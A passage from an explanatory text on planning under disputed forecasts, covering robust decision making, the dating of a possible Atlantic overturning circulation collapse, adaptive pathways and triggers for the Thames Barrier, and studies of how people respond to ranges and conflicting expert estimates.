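Next, the analysts propose a plan and map its performance across all the scenarios. They usually measure performance by regret, so that a plan isn't marked down for futures in which every plan does badly. The computer searches for the futures in which the plan does worst, and people use the results to repair or replace it. They repeat this until they have a plan that does reasonably well in almost every scenario, by all the parties' measures. Finally, the analysts describe the futures in which the plan still fails, so that the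 decision makers know what risks they are taking.

In the port example, let *L* be the loss if the port is unprotected, and let the expected loss be *L* times the chance of early arrival. Full protection costs 10, delay costs 2 plus the expected loss, and the staged plan costs 4 plus half the expected loss. The staged plan is cheapest when the expected loss is between 4 and 12. An error in *L* matters as much as an error in the chance of early arrival, which is what the experts dispute. If *L* is above about 31 instead of 20, the minimax-regret choice switches to full protection, even with the same three forecasts. Surveying the port to estimate *L* better might therefore help the government more than hiring a fourth forecaster.

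Lempert and colleagues tested the method on sustainable development in the twenty-first century, using a modified version of the Wonderland simulation. A group of RAND experts stood in for the interested parties, and the analysts used four different measures of success. They began with fixed policies, ranging from staying on the present course to a crash effort on the environment, and found that none was robust. They then tried policies that set environmental milestones, found futures in which one of these performed badly, and added a limit on costs. The resulting "safety valve" strategy set ten-year milestones and adjusted policy every year to reach them, unless doing so became too expensive. It did well compared with the alternatives over a wide range of futures and on all four measures. The analysts then asked the experts to invent surprises that broke with current trends, and tested the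 strategy against those too.

The exercise is good evidence that the method can expose a weak plan and lead to a better one. It is weaker evidence about environmental policy, and Lempert and colleagues decline to make any specific recommendation because their model was too simple and too few real stakeholders took part. In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) later applied the method to the mix of munitions that the armed forces should buy, and again found one strategy that was robust over a wide range of futures.

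A computer can search only the futures its model can produce, so surprises outside the model matter too. Analysts can also imply a probability without meaning to. If they report that a plan succeeds in 90 percent of the scenarios, readers will take this as a 90 percent chance of success, but the figure depends on how many scenarios of each kind the analysts happened to generate. It is more honest to report the conditions under which the plan fails and how likely they would have to be for another plan to be better.

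### A date for the collapse of an Atlantic current

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, brings warm water north and helps keep European winters mild. In the far north the water cools, sinks because it is cold and salty, and returns south at depth. Meltwater from Greenland dilutes the surface water, so less of it sinks. The weaker current carries less salt north, which weakens it further. Beyond some threshold, this feedback could shut the circulation down. Winter temperatures in London could then sometimes fall below −20°C, according to Common Dreams' *'Time for Half Measures Is Over'* (2026). GeekWeek's *Prądy Atlantyku mogą się załamać. Tego scenariusza nikt nie bierze pod uwagę* reports that in simulations the West African monsoon also weakens by 29 percent and the Indian summer monsoon by 19 percent.

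The IPCC's sixth report judged with medium confidence that the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation was very unlikely (a chance of at most 10 percent) to collapse this century. In July 2023, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen estimated in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* that it would collapse around the middle of the century if emissions continued on their current path.

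Scientists have measured the AMOC continuously only since 2004, so the Ditlevsens used an indirect record, the sea surface temperature in part of the North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020. They subtracted twice the average warming of the world's seas to leave the part that they attributed to the current. They described this record, X, with the equation

dX = −(A(X − *m*)² + λ) d*t* + σ dB,

where A and *m* are constants, σ dB stands for random disturbances, and λ measures how far the system is from its threshold. λ is negative today and reaches zero at the tipping point. Until then the record keeps returning to a stable level after each disturbance, at the rate α = 2√(A|λ|), and its variance is σ²/(2α). As λ approaches zero, the returns become slower and the swings larger. By the time three quarters of the distance has gone, for example, the rate has halved and the variance has doubled.

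The Ditlevsens found that, from about 1970, the variance and persistence of the swings were higher than before. They assumed that λ moves towards zero in a straight line, fitted the model to the record, and read off the date at which λ would reach zero. Their April 2023 preprint gave 2057, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2034 to 2128. The published article uses the same temperature dataset but gives an interval from 2037 to 2109, which is 22 years shorter.

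The published interval covers the error in fitting the model but assumes the model is right, including that a threshold exists and that the path towards it is a straight line. It leaves no probability that collapse never happens. A random disturbance could also tip the circulation before λ reaches zero. It would therefore be a mistake to read the interval as a 95 percent probability that collapse will happen between those years. If a planner gave the model one chance in five of being right, the chance of collapse by 2109 would still be about 20 percent from this source alone, but nobody has a good way to justify one in five.

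### Why the data may not support any date

Ben Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) argued in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* that historical data can't show when the AMOC will tip, even if one assumes that it has a tipping point and is approaching it. One problem is the temperature records. Coverage of the ocean has changed over time, and researchers fill the gaps by different methods. Better coverage or a different way of filling gaps can change the variance in the records without any change in the sea, which is a serious problem for a forecast that depends on changes in variance.

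*Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) supports the criticism. Van Westen and colleagues made the AMOC collapse in a complex climate model and applied the usual statistical warning signs to the simulated record. The results depended on which period before the collapse they analysed, which is a reason to distrust the statistics behind dates like the Ditlevsens'. They proposed a physical sign instead, a minimum in the fresh water that the AMOC carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. They still shared the Ditlevsens' alarm, concluding that the real current is on its way to tipping.

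The case against naming a date seems strong, but it doesn't make the risk smaller. Anyone who drops 2057, the middle of the interval, because the data can't support it also loses the reassurance of treating 2037 as the earliest year.

### What later research has added

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have not narrowed the range much. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) reports signs that the current is nearing a tipping point, while *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) suggests that it has not weakened so far. These findings may not directly contradict each other, since a current could lose stability before it weakens much.

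In February 2026, van Westen and Dijkstra reported another simulated collapse in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*. In the simulation, the Gulf Stream, which forms part of the AMOC, jumped 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the collapse. Satellites have recorded a northward drift near the same part of the American coast since 1993, which the researchers treat as indirect evidence that the AMOC is weakening now. In April, a team led by Valentin Portmann projected that the AMOC would slow by more than half by 2100, and Common Dreams reports that it could pass a tipping point by mid-century.

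On the other side, *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, also from 2026, notes that recent work has identified mechanisms that should stabilise the AMOC. It also says that none of the latest generation of climate models assessed by the IPCC showed an abrupt collapse in this century, although the panel lowered its confidence in that finding from the "high" of earlier reports. The Ditlevsens think such models tend to make the AMOC too stable, which would make the models' agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

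Researchers also disagree about what kind of event to expect. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) questions whether the collapses in simulations are true jumps between two stable states or temporary responses that might reverse. The review *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic* distinguishes a full collapse, which would take about a century, from an abrupt cooling of the northern Atlantic within about a decade. It estimates the chance of abrupt cooling at 45.5 percent from one generation of climate models and 36.4 percent from the next. A government that asks only about full collapse could therefore miss a faster event that is much more likely in the models.

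Direct measurement won't settle the matter soon. The same review cites an estimate that the instruments in place since 2004 need at least 29 to 67 years of data to detect a decline at 90 percent confidence, which puts detection between 2033 and 2071. The Ditlevsens' published interval begins in 2037, so on their estimate the current could tip before the instruments confirm a decline.

### What governments have done

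Iceland has begun preparing for the possible collapse of an Atlantic Ocean current without a date for when it might happen. *Iceland sees security risk, existential threat in Atlantic Ocean current’s possible collapse* (Withers and Jacobsen, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the government had designated the possible collapse a national security concern and an existential threat. According to Večernji list's *Nacija upozorena na moguću katastrofu*, this was the first time anyone had formally presented a specific climate phenomenon to the country's National Security Council in those terms. The ministries now have to coordinate a response, and they are examining energy, food, infrastructure and international transport while working on a disaster preparedness policy. Jóhann Páll Jóhannsson, the climate minister, says it would be irresponsible to wait for complete certainty.

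Other governments have mostly paid for research. Britain told Reuters that it was following scientific reports that an abrupt collapse is unlikely this century, and it has put more than £81 million into studying the problem. That spending could be worthwhile even if a collapse is unlikely. If the research eventually cut the damage from a collapse by £81 billion, it would pay for itself at a 0.1 percent chance of collapse, before any discounting. Norway wants more research before it decides whether to call the AMOC a security risk. The Netherlands is studying what a slowdown would mean for its sea defences, according to N1's *Klimatska noćna mora vreba iz Atlantika. Europljani tek sad počinju obraćati pažnju*, and Nordic ministers have begun to discuss the threat.

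Almost any rule would support these cheap steps. The harder decisions concern reservoirs, coastal defences and other works that will last for decades, and few governments have considered them yet. Brenden Jongman and Jim Hall of Oxford University examined 91 national adaptation plans submitted to the United Nations. GeekWeek reports that only Brazil's and Ireland's mentioned the AMOC, and neither set out specific measures. Jongman and Hall recommend testing new investments against a strong weakening of the current and favouring flexible designs, which is close to the approach of Lempert and colleagues.

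Suppose a flexible design adds 2 percent to the price of a reservoir and would avoid a loss worth 50 percent of the price if the AMOC collapsed during the reservoir's life. The extra expense is worthwhile if the chance of collapse in that time is above 4 percent, so the engineers don't need to know the year of collapse. The IPCC's range of 0 to 10 percent spans that threshold. Under minimax regret, the flexible design is slightly better within this range, because the builder would waste at most 2 percent of the price by choosing it and could lose an expected 3 percent by refusing it. However, the IPCC has only medium confidence in the range, and a country that depends on the reservoir for drinking water has reason to consider chances above 10 percent as well, which would make the case for flexibility much stronger.

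## Plans that change as evidence arrives

A flexible reservoir is worth its extra cost only if its owners enlarge it in time. They have to decide beforehand which measurements to watch and what reading will trigger construction. People who disagree about when the conditions will arrive can then still agree on how to respond. They still have to consider dates, because building takes years and has to begin before the old defences stop working.

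### Adaptive pathways

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes the best-known method for making plans that change as evidence arrives. Robust decision making searches for the futures in which a plan fails, and the pathways method adds a way to decide what to do next and how early to begin.

Analysts start with the existing measure and work out the condition at which it no longer meets its objective. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, call this an adaptation tipping point. For a sea wall, it might be half a metre of sea-level rise, because storms would then send water over the top more often than the town accepts. Engineers can often agree on that amount while climate scientists still disagree about the year the sea will reach it.

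The analysts use forecasts only after this, to estimate the range of dates on which the condition could arrive. They list the measures that could replace the wall, find the tipping point of each, and draw the possible sequences like a metro map, with stations where a planner can switch from one measure to another. Some choices rule out others. If a town lets a developer build flats right behind the wall, it may have no room to widen the wall later. There are also opportunity tipping points, such as the year when an old wall needs rebuilding anyway and a higher one costs little more.

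The planners then choose a first step, the indicators they will watch (often called signposts), and a trigger for each later step. After that, they track the indicators and revise the map when the evidence changes. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, a 2013 study, tried the method on the Rhine delta and concluded that it deserved further testing and use.

### When will the sea reach this height?

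A town whose sea wall will fail once the sea rises half a metre needs projections that give a range of dates for that rise, so that it can decide when to start work. Coastal planners used to ask instead how high the sea would be in 2100. The IPCC's sixth report puts the likely rise in global average sea level by then at 0.32–0.62 metres if emissions are low and 0.63–1.01 metres if they are very high, compared with 1995–2014. Projections in this form show the town that it may have a problem by 2100, but not when to start work.

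| Rise in average sea level | Likely dates, low emissions | Likely dates, very high emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | about 2080–2170 | about 2070–2090 |
| 1.0 m | about 2150 to after 2300 | about 2100–2150 |

For the half-metre rise, the early ends of the two ranges are ten years apart, while the late ends are 80 years apart. The dispute about future emissions therefore has little effect on when a cautious town must be ready, but a large effect on how long the present wall might last if the town is lucky.

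"Likely" here means a chance of at least two in three, so there is roughly a one in six chance that the sea reaches this level before the range begins. Under the cost rule for planning dates, the early end of the range suits a town for which being a year late is about five times as bad as being a year early. A town with more to lose should plan for an even earlier date, because these ranges leave out the fastest kinds of ice-sheet loss. The IPCC could not rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 under very high emissions. Towns also have to add any sinking of their own land to the projected rise, as in south-east England.

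Suppose a town's wall fails once the sea has risen 0.5 metres. The town could raise the wall, which takes 15 years including the time to decide and protects against a rise of up to 1.0 metre, or build a tidal barrier, which takes 30 years. The next table uses the early end of each range.

| Step | Ready by, very high emissions | Latest start | Ready by, low emissions | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
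| Raise the wall | 2070 | 2055 | 2080 | 2065 |
| Build the barrier after raising the wall | 2100 | 2070 | 2150 | 2120 |
| Build the barrier without raising the wall | 2070 | 2040 | 2080 | 2050 |

Raising the wall postpones the barrier decision by 30 years in the first case and 70 in the second. The delay has value in itself, because by 2070 the town will have a much better idea of how fast the sea is rising. Comparing only the cost of the wall with the cost of the barrier would leave out this benefit.

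### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London has had a plan of this type since 2012. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) describes the city's flood defences, which include 350 kilometres of walls and embankments, several smaller barriers and the Thames Barrier. The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich that operators can close when a high tide or storm surge is coming. The defences protect more than 1.4 million people.

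The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, divides the work into three phases. Until 2035 it maintains the existing defences and protects land that later works will need. Between 2035 and 2050 it raises walls and, in about 2040, chooses one of seven options for the barrier, including upgrading it or replacing it with a new one farther east. After 2050 it carries out the chosen option. The Agency can change these dates based on its monitoring results.

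The monitoring covers ten indicators, including sea level, river flow, and the number of people and properties on the floodplain, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). The first full review followed, and the Agency published the revised plan in 2023.

| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline in the 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
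| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option in place | 2070 | 2070 |

The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* adds that all the options remain open until the decision.

*Tackling tidal flood risk* (Climate London, 2023) explains that the sea was rising about as fast as the 2012 plan had assumed, so there was no reason to move the 2070 date. But the barrier was closing more often, which suggested raising the upstream walls sooner. Higher walls in central London would let the Agency allow higher tides up the river and close the barrier less often. Engineers need time between closures for maintenance, and Brand and Haigh put the limit at an average of 50 closures a year, beyond which the barrier may become unreliable.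 Raising the upstream walls would postpone this tipping point.

On 6 August 2026 the Environment Agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). Later that month the Financial Times reported that senior officials had told ministers the Thames Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because heavier use was wearing it out. According to The Greenwich Wire (2026), the newspaper also reported that closures would reach 50 a year by 2035. The upstream walls aren't due until 2050. Caroline Douglass, the Agency's director for flood risk, replied that the Agency was "actively assessing options" for upgrading or replacing the barrier.

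If the officials are right, the sea-level readings were falsely reassuring, because the sea was rising as expected while the gates were wearing out early. Wear on the gates or the hours available for maintenance would probably have been a better guide to the replacement date, since these indicate how close the gates are to failing.

### The arithmetic of a trigger

A trigger works only if it leaves enough time to act:

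warning time > detection time + decision time + building time.

Warning time runs from when the indicator passes the trigger to when the old measure fails. Detection time is how long it takes someone to notice and confirm that the indicator has passed the trigger. If reviews happen every five years, a change just after one review can go unreported for almost five years.

For a sea wall, let *H* be the rise at which it fails, *r* the average yearly rise from now on, and *n* the total years needed for detection, decision and building. The trigger then has to be lower than

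*H* − *r* × *n*.

Suppose a wall fails when the sea has risen 0.5 metres, and a barrier takes 30 years in all. The trigger for starting the barrier can be as high as 0.35 metres if the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, but no higher than 0.20 metres if it rises by 10 millimetres a year.

The trigger should be based on the average rate of rise over the next 30 years, which may be well above today's. Researchers at the University of Southampton found that the rise in the Thames Estuary is accelerating rapidly. A town that measured 4 millimetres a year and assumed that rate would continue would set its trigger at 0.38 metres. If the rate then averaged 10 millimetres a year, the town would have 12 years to do a 30-year job. Planners should therefore use the fastest rate they consider credible. Experts will still disagree about that rate, but they no longer have to agree about the rest of the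 range.

The Thames plan left no spare time even before the news of 2026. A new barrier could take up to 30 years, so one chosen in 2040 might not be ready until 2070, the last acceptable year under the published plan. If the barrier is needed between 2050 and 2060, allowing the full 30 years means deciding between 2020 and 2030. If ministers chose a new barrier today and it took 30 years, it would be ready in 2056.

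London's barrier opened in 1984, 31 years after the flood of 1953. Construction didn't begin until 1974, because arguing, choosing and designing took the first 21 years. Officials didn't settle on a site until the late 1960s. Planners can do much of this preparatory work before any trigger is reached, by surveying the ground, comparing designs and reserving a site. If this cut the total from 30 years to 20, the town in the example could wait for a rise of 0.30 metres instead of 0.20, even in the fast case.

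### What an open option is worth

A simple comparison of costs leaves out the value of waiting for a trigger. Suppose a town thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the sea will rise fast, and it will know in ten years whether that is happening. It would need a large wall costing 100 if the sea rises fast, but a small wall costing 40 would be enough if the sea rises slowly.

Building the large wall now costs 100 whatever happens. Building the small one now and replacing it if necessary costs 40 + 0.4 × 100 = 80 on average. The town can also pay 5 to reserve the land, wait ten years and build the right wall, for an average of 5 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 40 = 69. Waiting saves 11 compared with the next cheapest plan, entirely because the town avoids building the wrong wall. Interest on the unspent money would add to the saving.

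The saving can disappear in several ways. A flood may come during the ten years of waiting. If it would do damage of 200 and either wall would have stopped it, waiting is the better plan only while the chance of a flood in that period is below 5.5 percent. The town may also learn nothing in the ten years, in which case it faces the same choice and has spent 5 for no benefit. Finally, if the town doesn't reserve the land and housing covers it, a large wall might cost 150 instead of 100, which would raise the average cost of waiting to 84. Paying the reservation fee of 5 prevents an expected loss of 20 from the higher building cost.

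The Environment Agency seems to take the need to reserve land seriously. It has intervened in planning applications near the barrier, warning against ground-floor homes, and in the 2023 plan it asks councils to write riverside strategies into their local plans by 2030. Reserving land has drawbacks for others, though. Groups in Charlton had hoped that new riverside buildings would be low, and the council's draft plan now proposes taller ones.

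Building something that can be extended later also keeps an option open, and is often cheaper than waiting. The town could build a small wall for 50, on foundations strong enough for a large one, and raise it later for 45 if needed. With a 40% chance of having to raise it, the average cost is 50 + 0.4 × 45 = 68. That is slightly less than the cost of waiting, and the town has a wall in the meantime.

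London has gained from waiting before. In the late 2000s the environment minister, Phil Woolas, said that ministers would have to decide "some time next year" on a new barrier costing £20 billion. The Independent's *Call for second Thames barrier planned* reported that experts feared the existing one might not cope after 2030. The government did not build the new barrier, and the Agency later judged that the old one could serve until 2070. At an interest rate of 3 percent, postponing a £20 billion project is worth £600 million a year. Even if the old barrier has to be replaced in 2050, that is 20 years later than the experts feared. But waiting helped because there was time to spare, and with a 30-year lead time, a need in the 2050s leaves almost none.

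### Noisy readings

An indicator can reach its trigger by chance. In the winter of 2013–14 the Thames Barrier closed 50 times, exactly the yearly limit. Outside that season it has averaged about four closures a year since 1982. A planner who treated the limit as a trigger for any single year might have ordered a new barrier in 2014. According to Carbon Brief, the Environment Agency said that the limit is an average over time and that one bad year doesn't push the risk of failure too high. Closures fell back in later years, which supported the agency's view.

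Averaging removes the false alarm, because a ten-year average containing that winter and nine ordinary years is under nine closures, far below the limit of 50. But it also delays detection. Suppose closures climb evenly from 5 in 2026 to 50 in 2035. In 2035 the ten-year average is only 27.5, and a planner who relied on it would think there was plenty of time left.

The number of closures is especially hard to plan around because it doesn't rise in a straight line. The gates now close for exceptional tides, but as the sea rises they will have to close for ordinary ones, which are far more common. Past closures are therefore a poor guide to how soon the limit will arrive. Brand and Haigh address this with a tool that simulates many possible futures, including changes in tides, storm surges, river flow and the accuracy of flood forecasts, and gives a minimum, average and maximum number of closures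 for later years. A trigger based on this projection can come years before one based on past closures. The drawback is that planners again depend on a model, which people who dislike the decision can dispute.

### Disputed and neglected triggers

Anyone who would lose from the next step has a reason to dispute the measurement that triggers it. The count of Thames Barrier closures is open to dispute because the Agency partly controls it. By 18 February 2014 the barrier had closed 43 times that season, and Carbon Brief found that only 5 of those closures were for tidal floods. The other 38 held back the tide so that a swollen river could drain. If the Agency stopped closing the gates for river floods, the count could stay below the limit for longer.

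Closing the barrier less often would slow the wear on its gates. One expert in e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, a repost of a Guardian article, was fairly confident that the barrier could last until 2050 or 2060 if the Environment Agency stopped closing it for river floods, improved its forecasts and at some point raised the walls. But fewer closures may increase the flood risk for people farther up the river. In the Agency's *West London Communities project*, officials are working with residents between Richmond and Sunbury on flood protection from 2035 onwards, when they expect to change the rules for closing the barrier. These residents could fairly object that a limit meant to protect London's defences is moving some of the risk to them. Reporting tidal and river closures separately would at least show how much of any change in the number of closures comes from the sea and how much from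 the Agency's rules.

The experts also disagree about whether the decision date is early enough. The Agency told the Guardian that a decision by 2040 would allow a new barrier to be working by 2070, but the hydrologist Hannah Cloke pointed out that the existing barrier opened 31 years after the 1953 flood. By that measure, the Agency's schedule is a year short. This matters little if the new barrier isn't needed until 2070, but it could be a serious problem if the existing one wears out in the 2050s.

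A clear trigger may also lead to nothing if nobody has the money or power to act. Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that the upstream walls depend on many separate landowners, and that some people within the Environment Agency doubt the work is feasible. The government has not said how it would pay for a new barrier. The barrier would cost £20 billion or more, while the Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* gives £16.2 billion for the whole programme up to 2100, including the barrier's replacement.

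The usual defence of adaptive plans is that regular reviews make a warning harder to ignore, and the 2023 review partly supports this. The Agency carried out the review it had promised and brought two deadlines forward by 10 and 15 years. It is much less clear that the review got anyone to fund the work. An agency can easily move a deadline, but a minister who has to find £20 billion can always ask for another study. A series of smaller triggers may work better, with the first releasing money only for design and ground surveys. It also helps to set a final date by which ministers must decide even if no indicator has reached its trigger, so that a dispute about the readings can't postpone the decision indefinitely. The 2040 deadline already does this for the Thames, though that date may now be too late.

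### Changes that give little warning

Some events leave no time between the signal and the damage. The North Sea flood of 1953 was both at once for London and the Netherlands. The Dutch began strengthening their dikes immediately afterwards and needed about half a century to finish, according to ClimateChangePost. If an ice sheet broke up quickly, any trigger based on past sea level could come too late. The Atlantic current is even harder to plan for, because instruments may need decades of readings to confirm a decline, and the current could collapse before then. Companies that tie safety measures to the tested abilities of their AI models have a similar problem if those abilities jump between tests.

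If the shortest credible warning is five years and the defence takes thirty, the planner knows in advance that no indicator can trigger the work in time. The planner has to begin before there is any signal or accept the risk. Choosing between these means weighing disputed probabilities across the full range of forecasts. The pathways method limits this difficulty to measures whose lead time is longer than the warning.

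Planners can also shorten the lead time by preparing early. Suppose that complete designs, permits and land for a new Thames barrier would cost £400 million and cut the remaining lead time from 30 years to 10, about as long as the first one took to build. If a major flood would do £20 billion of damage, the preparation pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that flood by two percentage points. London also used cheaper protection while it waited for its first barrier. The authorities kept a network of sirens, which they tested occasionally, and ran advertisements urging people to plan for a flood.

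## How people respond to a date, a range or an open disagreement

A siren or an advertisement protects people only if they act on it, and officials often fear that people won't if experts disagree in public. When Japan's earthquake committee published two probabilities, one mayor worried that residents would become less careful. Officials may also fear that a wide range makes experts look incompetent, or lets people pick whichever date suits them. Psychologists and economists have tested similar worries, but mostly with probabilities and current statistics, so their results apply to disputed dates only by analogy.

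### Insurers with disagreeing advisers

Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 people at American insurance companies, most of them actuaries, to set premiums for insuring a house against a $100,000 claim from a fire, flood or hurricane. Two modelling firms estimated the yearly chance of a claim. In one version, both firms said 1 percent. In another, both gave a range of 0.5 to 2 percent. In the third, one firm was confident the chance was 0.5 percent and the other was confident it was 2 percent. Each participant priced all three hazards, with a different version of the advice for each.

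The next table gives the average premium for one year's cover. The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

| Hazard | Both firms say 1% | Both say 0.5–2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

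The insurers charged 25 percent more for a shared range than for an agreed figure, and 30 percent more for a disagreement. Cabantous and colleagues conclude that insurers dislike uncertainty about probabilities, but much of the increase has a simpler explanation. The average of 0.5 and 2 percent is 1.25 percent, so an insurer who gave both figures equal weight would expect to pay out $1,250 a year instead of $1,000. The average premium exceeded these expected payouts by 28 percent whether the firms agreed on a figure or a range, and by 33 percent when they disagreed.

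The paper tests this explanation and still finds a significant dislike of uncertainty, but it puts the expected payout at $1,125, which makes the extra margin look larger than it was. The medians are better evidence for its conclusion. The median premium equaled the expected payout when the firms agreed on 1 percent, but was 20 percent above it for a shared range and 54 percent above it for a disagreement. Many of the insurers therefore probably added something for uncertainty, though how much is hard to say.

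Overall, the difference between a shared range and an open disagreement was small and not statistically significant, though for fire the insurers charged significantly less when the firms disagreed. Disagreement still did not make these professionals treat the risk as less serious than an agreed estimate of 1 percent.

Disagreement damaged the advisers' reputation only when it was about fire. All the insurers who read that the two firms agreed about fire rated both as competent, but only 60 percent did when the firms disagreed. For hurricanes, 66 percent rated both as competent when they agreed and 69 percent when they disagreed. Insurers have long records of house fires and expect experts to agree about them, but about half found it odd that two firms would give exactly the same figure for hurricanes. Predicting a great earthquake or the first large quantum computer is more like predicting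 hurricanes than house fires, so experts who disagree about the date may lose less credibility than they fear.

The study was small, with 25 to 29 answers for each combination of hazard and advice, and no real money was at stake. The insurers were volunteers who answered a notice from their trade associations. Residents deciding whether to fix their bookshelves to the wall may respond quite differently.

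### Vague agreement or precise conflict

An open disagreement among experts can be more unsettling than a range they all accept, even when both contain the same information. *Conflictive Uncertainty*, a review of how people react to conflicting information, distinguishes doubt about the facts from doubt about the people who report them. An open disagreement raises both kinds of doubt, while a shared range mainly raises doubt about the facts.

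In *Conflict aversion*, Smithson (1999) reported three studies in which people generally preferred two sources that gave the same vague message to two that contradicted each other. This preference was marked when the outcome was good, but people split almost evenly when it was bad. When a bad outcome was very likely, they tended to prefer the sources that disagreed, perhaps because one of them still offered some hope. Whatever the outcome, they found the contradictory sources less credible. People may therefore not mind hearing two dates for a disaster, but they may trust the experts less.

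*Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes* (Smithson, Priest and colleagues, 2019) measured the preference in 470 North American adults, who each played a gallery curator choosing between pairs of experts on forged paintings. Participants chose a pair that agreed on every painting over an unsure or divided pair more than 80 percent of the time. Between an unsure pair and a divided one, they chose the unsure pair 65 percent of the time. When they could see the verdict on each painting instead of only the totals, the figure fell to 57 percent. Showing where experts disagree may make the disagreement a little easier to accept, which is one more reason to publish a logic tree. However, the choices were hypothetical, and they involved a good outcome, finding genuine paintings. Smithson had earlier found that the preference was stronger for good outcomes.

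It is also doubtful that such preferences matter to the public, because residents see whatever forecast the authorities publish and don't choose between a vague version and a divided one. Dan, Sanghvi and Levy (2025) tested both situations in *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*. When participants chose between a small certain payment and a larger uncertain one, it made no difference whether the uncertainty came from a range the sources agreed on or from two conflicting sources. Participants overwhelmingly avoided conflict only when they had to choose between it and an equivalent range.

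The suggested explanation is that people who see conflicting estimates on their own turn them into a range. If one source gives 25 percent and another gives 75 percent, they read this as "somewhere from 25 to 75". That may be harmless for a lottery, but it is a mistake when the figures come from rival models, as Japan's two earthquake probabilities do. A statement that presents rival models should therefore say that they rest on incompatible assumptions and that the truth need not lie between their figures.

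### Reading a range to suit oneself

A range such as "between 2030 and 2060" doesn't show whether the middle dates are more likely than the ends. *At Home on the Range?* (2015) found in three studies that people differ substantially in how they imagine probability is spread across a range. One reader may think every year is equally likely while another thinks the middle years are most likely, so they could reasonably make different plans from the same range.

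People may also read a range in the way that suits them. In two studies reported in *Seeing what you want to see* (2017), on topics including climate change and American gun laws, Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues found that people's motives and political outlook influenced where they thought the probability lay within a range. The effect remained after the researchers allowed for skill with numbers and general reasoning ability, but it weakened when they made the correct interpretation clear. A company that would rather not pay for new encryption could read "2030 to 2060" as "probably the 2050s" without noticing that it had chosen that interpretation.

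Simpler numbers alone may not solve the problem. Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, gave 1,202 online participants small tables of data on subjects such as gun control and welfare. Participants more often drew the correct conclusion when it agreed with their politics. Those who were better with numbers did better overall but showed the same gap, and easier tables didn't remove it. Some participants may have been sensibly combining the data with what they already believed. Unlike those tables, a bare range leaves out something the reader needs, the shape of the distribution. The forecaster can supply it by saying, for example, that half the probability lies before 2038.

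People who dislike a single date can dismiss the forecaster, so giving one doesn't prevent wishful reading. When two experts name different dates, people can also choose the expert whose date they prefer. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating imprecise or conflicting beliefs*, found that people give extra weight to advisers who express certainty. In a public dispute about dates, this would favour the expert who admits the least doubt, even though that expert may well be the worst calibrated.

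### Trust in people who admit uncertainty

The largest experiments tested whether a range makes people trust a number, or its source, less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, studied 4,249 people across four online experiments. Participants read a short text about unemployment, migration, global warming or the number of tigers in India. The text gave a figure alone, a figure with a range, or a figure with a sentence saying that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

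Psychologists measure such effects with *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and had almost no effect on trust in its source (0.03, which could easily be chance). The sentence without numbers lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and in the source by 0.21.

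The team then tested a range in a real news story on the BBC website with 1,531 readers. Some read that unemployment had risen to 3.9 percent, and others that it had risen to an estimated 3.9 percent, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The second group saw the figure as slightly less certain but trusted it and the statisticians about as much as the first group did.

In one of the experiments, a range with a central figure did not significantly reduce trust in the number, but a range without one did. Words such as "estimated" and "around" did not make readers see a figure as less certain, so "around 2040" probably sounds about as certain as "2040". Readers also saw a range as no less certain when its width was doubled, presumably because the text didn't indicate what counted as wide. They may likewise see a forecast of 2030 to 2060 as no less certain than one of 2040 to 2050.

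The same pattern appeared in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues told 10,519 people that about 17 percent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 percent lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale but had no significant effect on trust in the source.

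Their second study comes closest to a forecast. It gave 2,309 people in Britain the average number of daily deaths, either for the past week or as a prediction for the coming one. The prediction was 591 a day, and some readers also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. The range did not significantly change trust in the number or its source. But it also didn't make the prediction seem less certain, so readers may hardly have noticed it. The study was too small to detect an effect of around 0.1 reliably, and results for a forecast of next week may not apply to a forecast for 2050.

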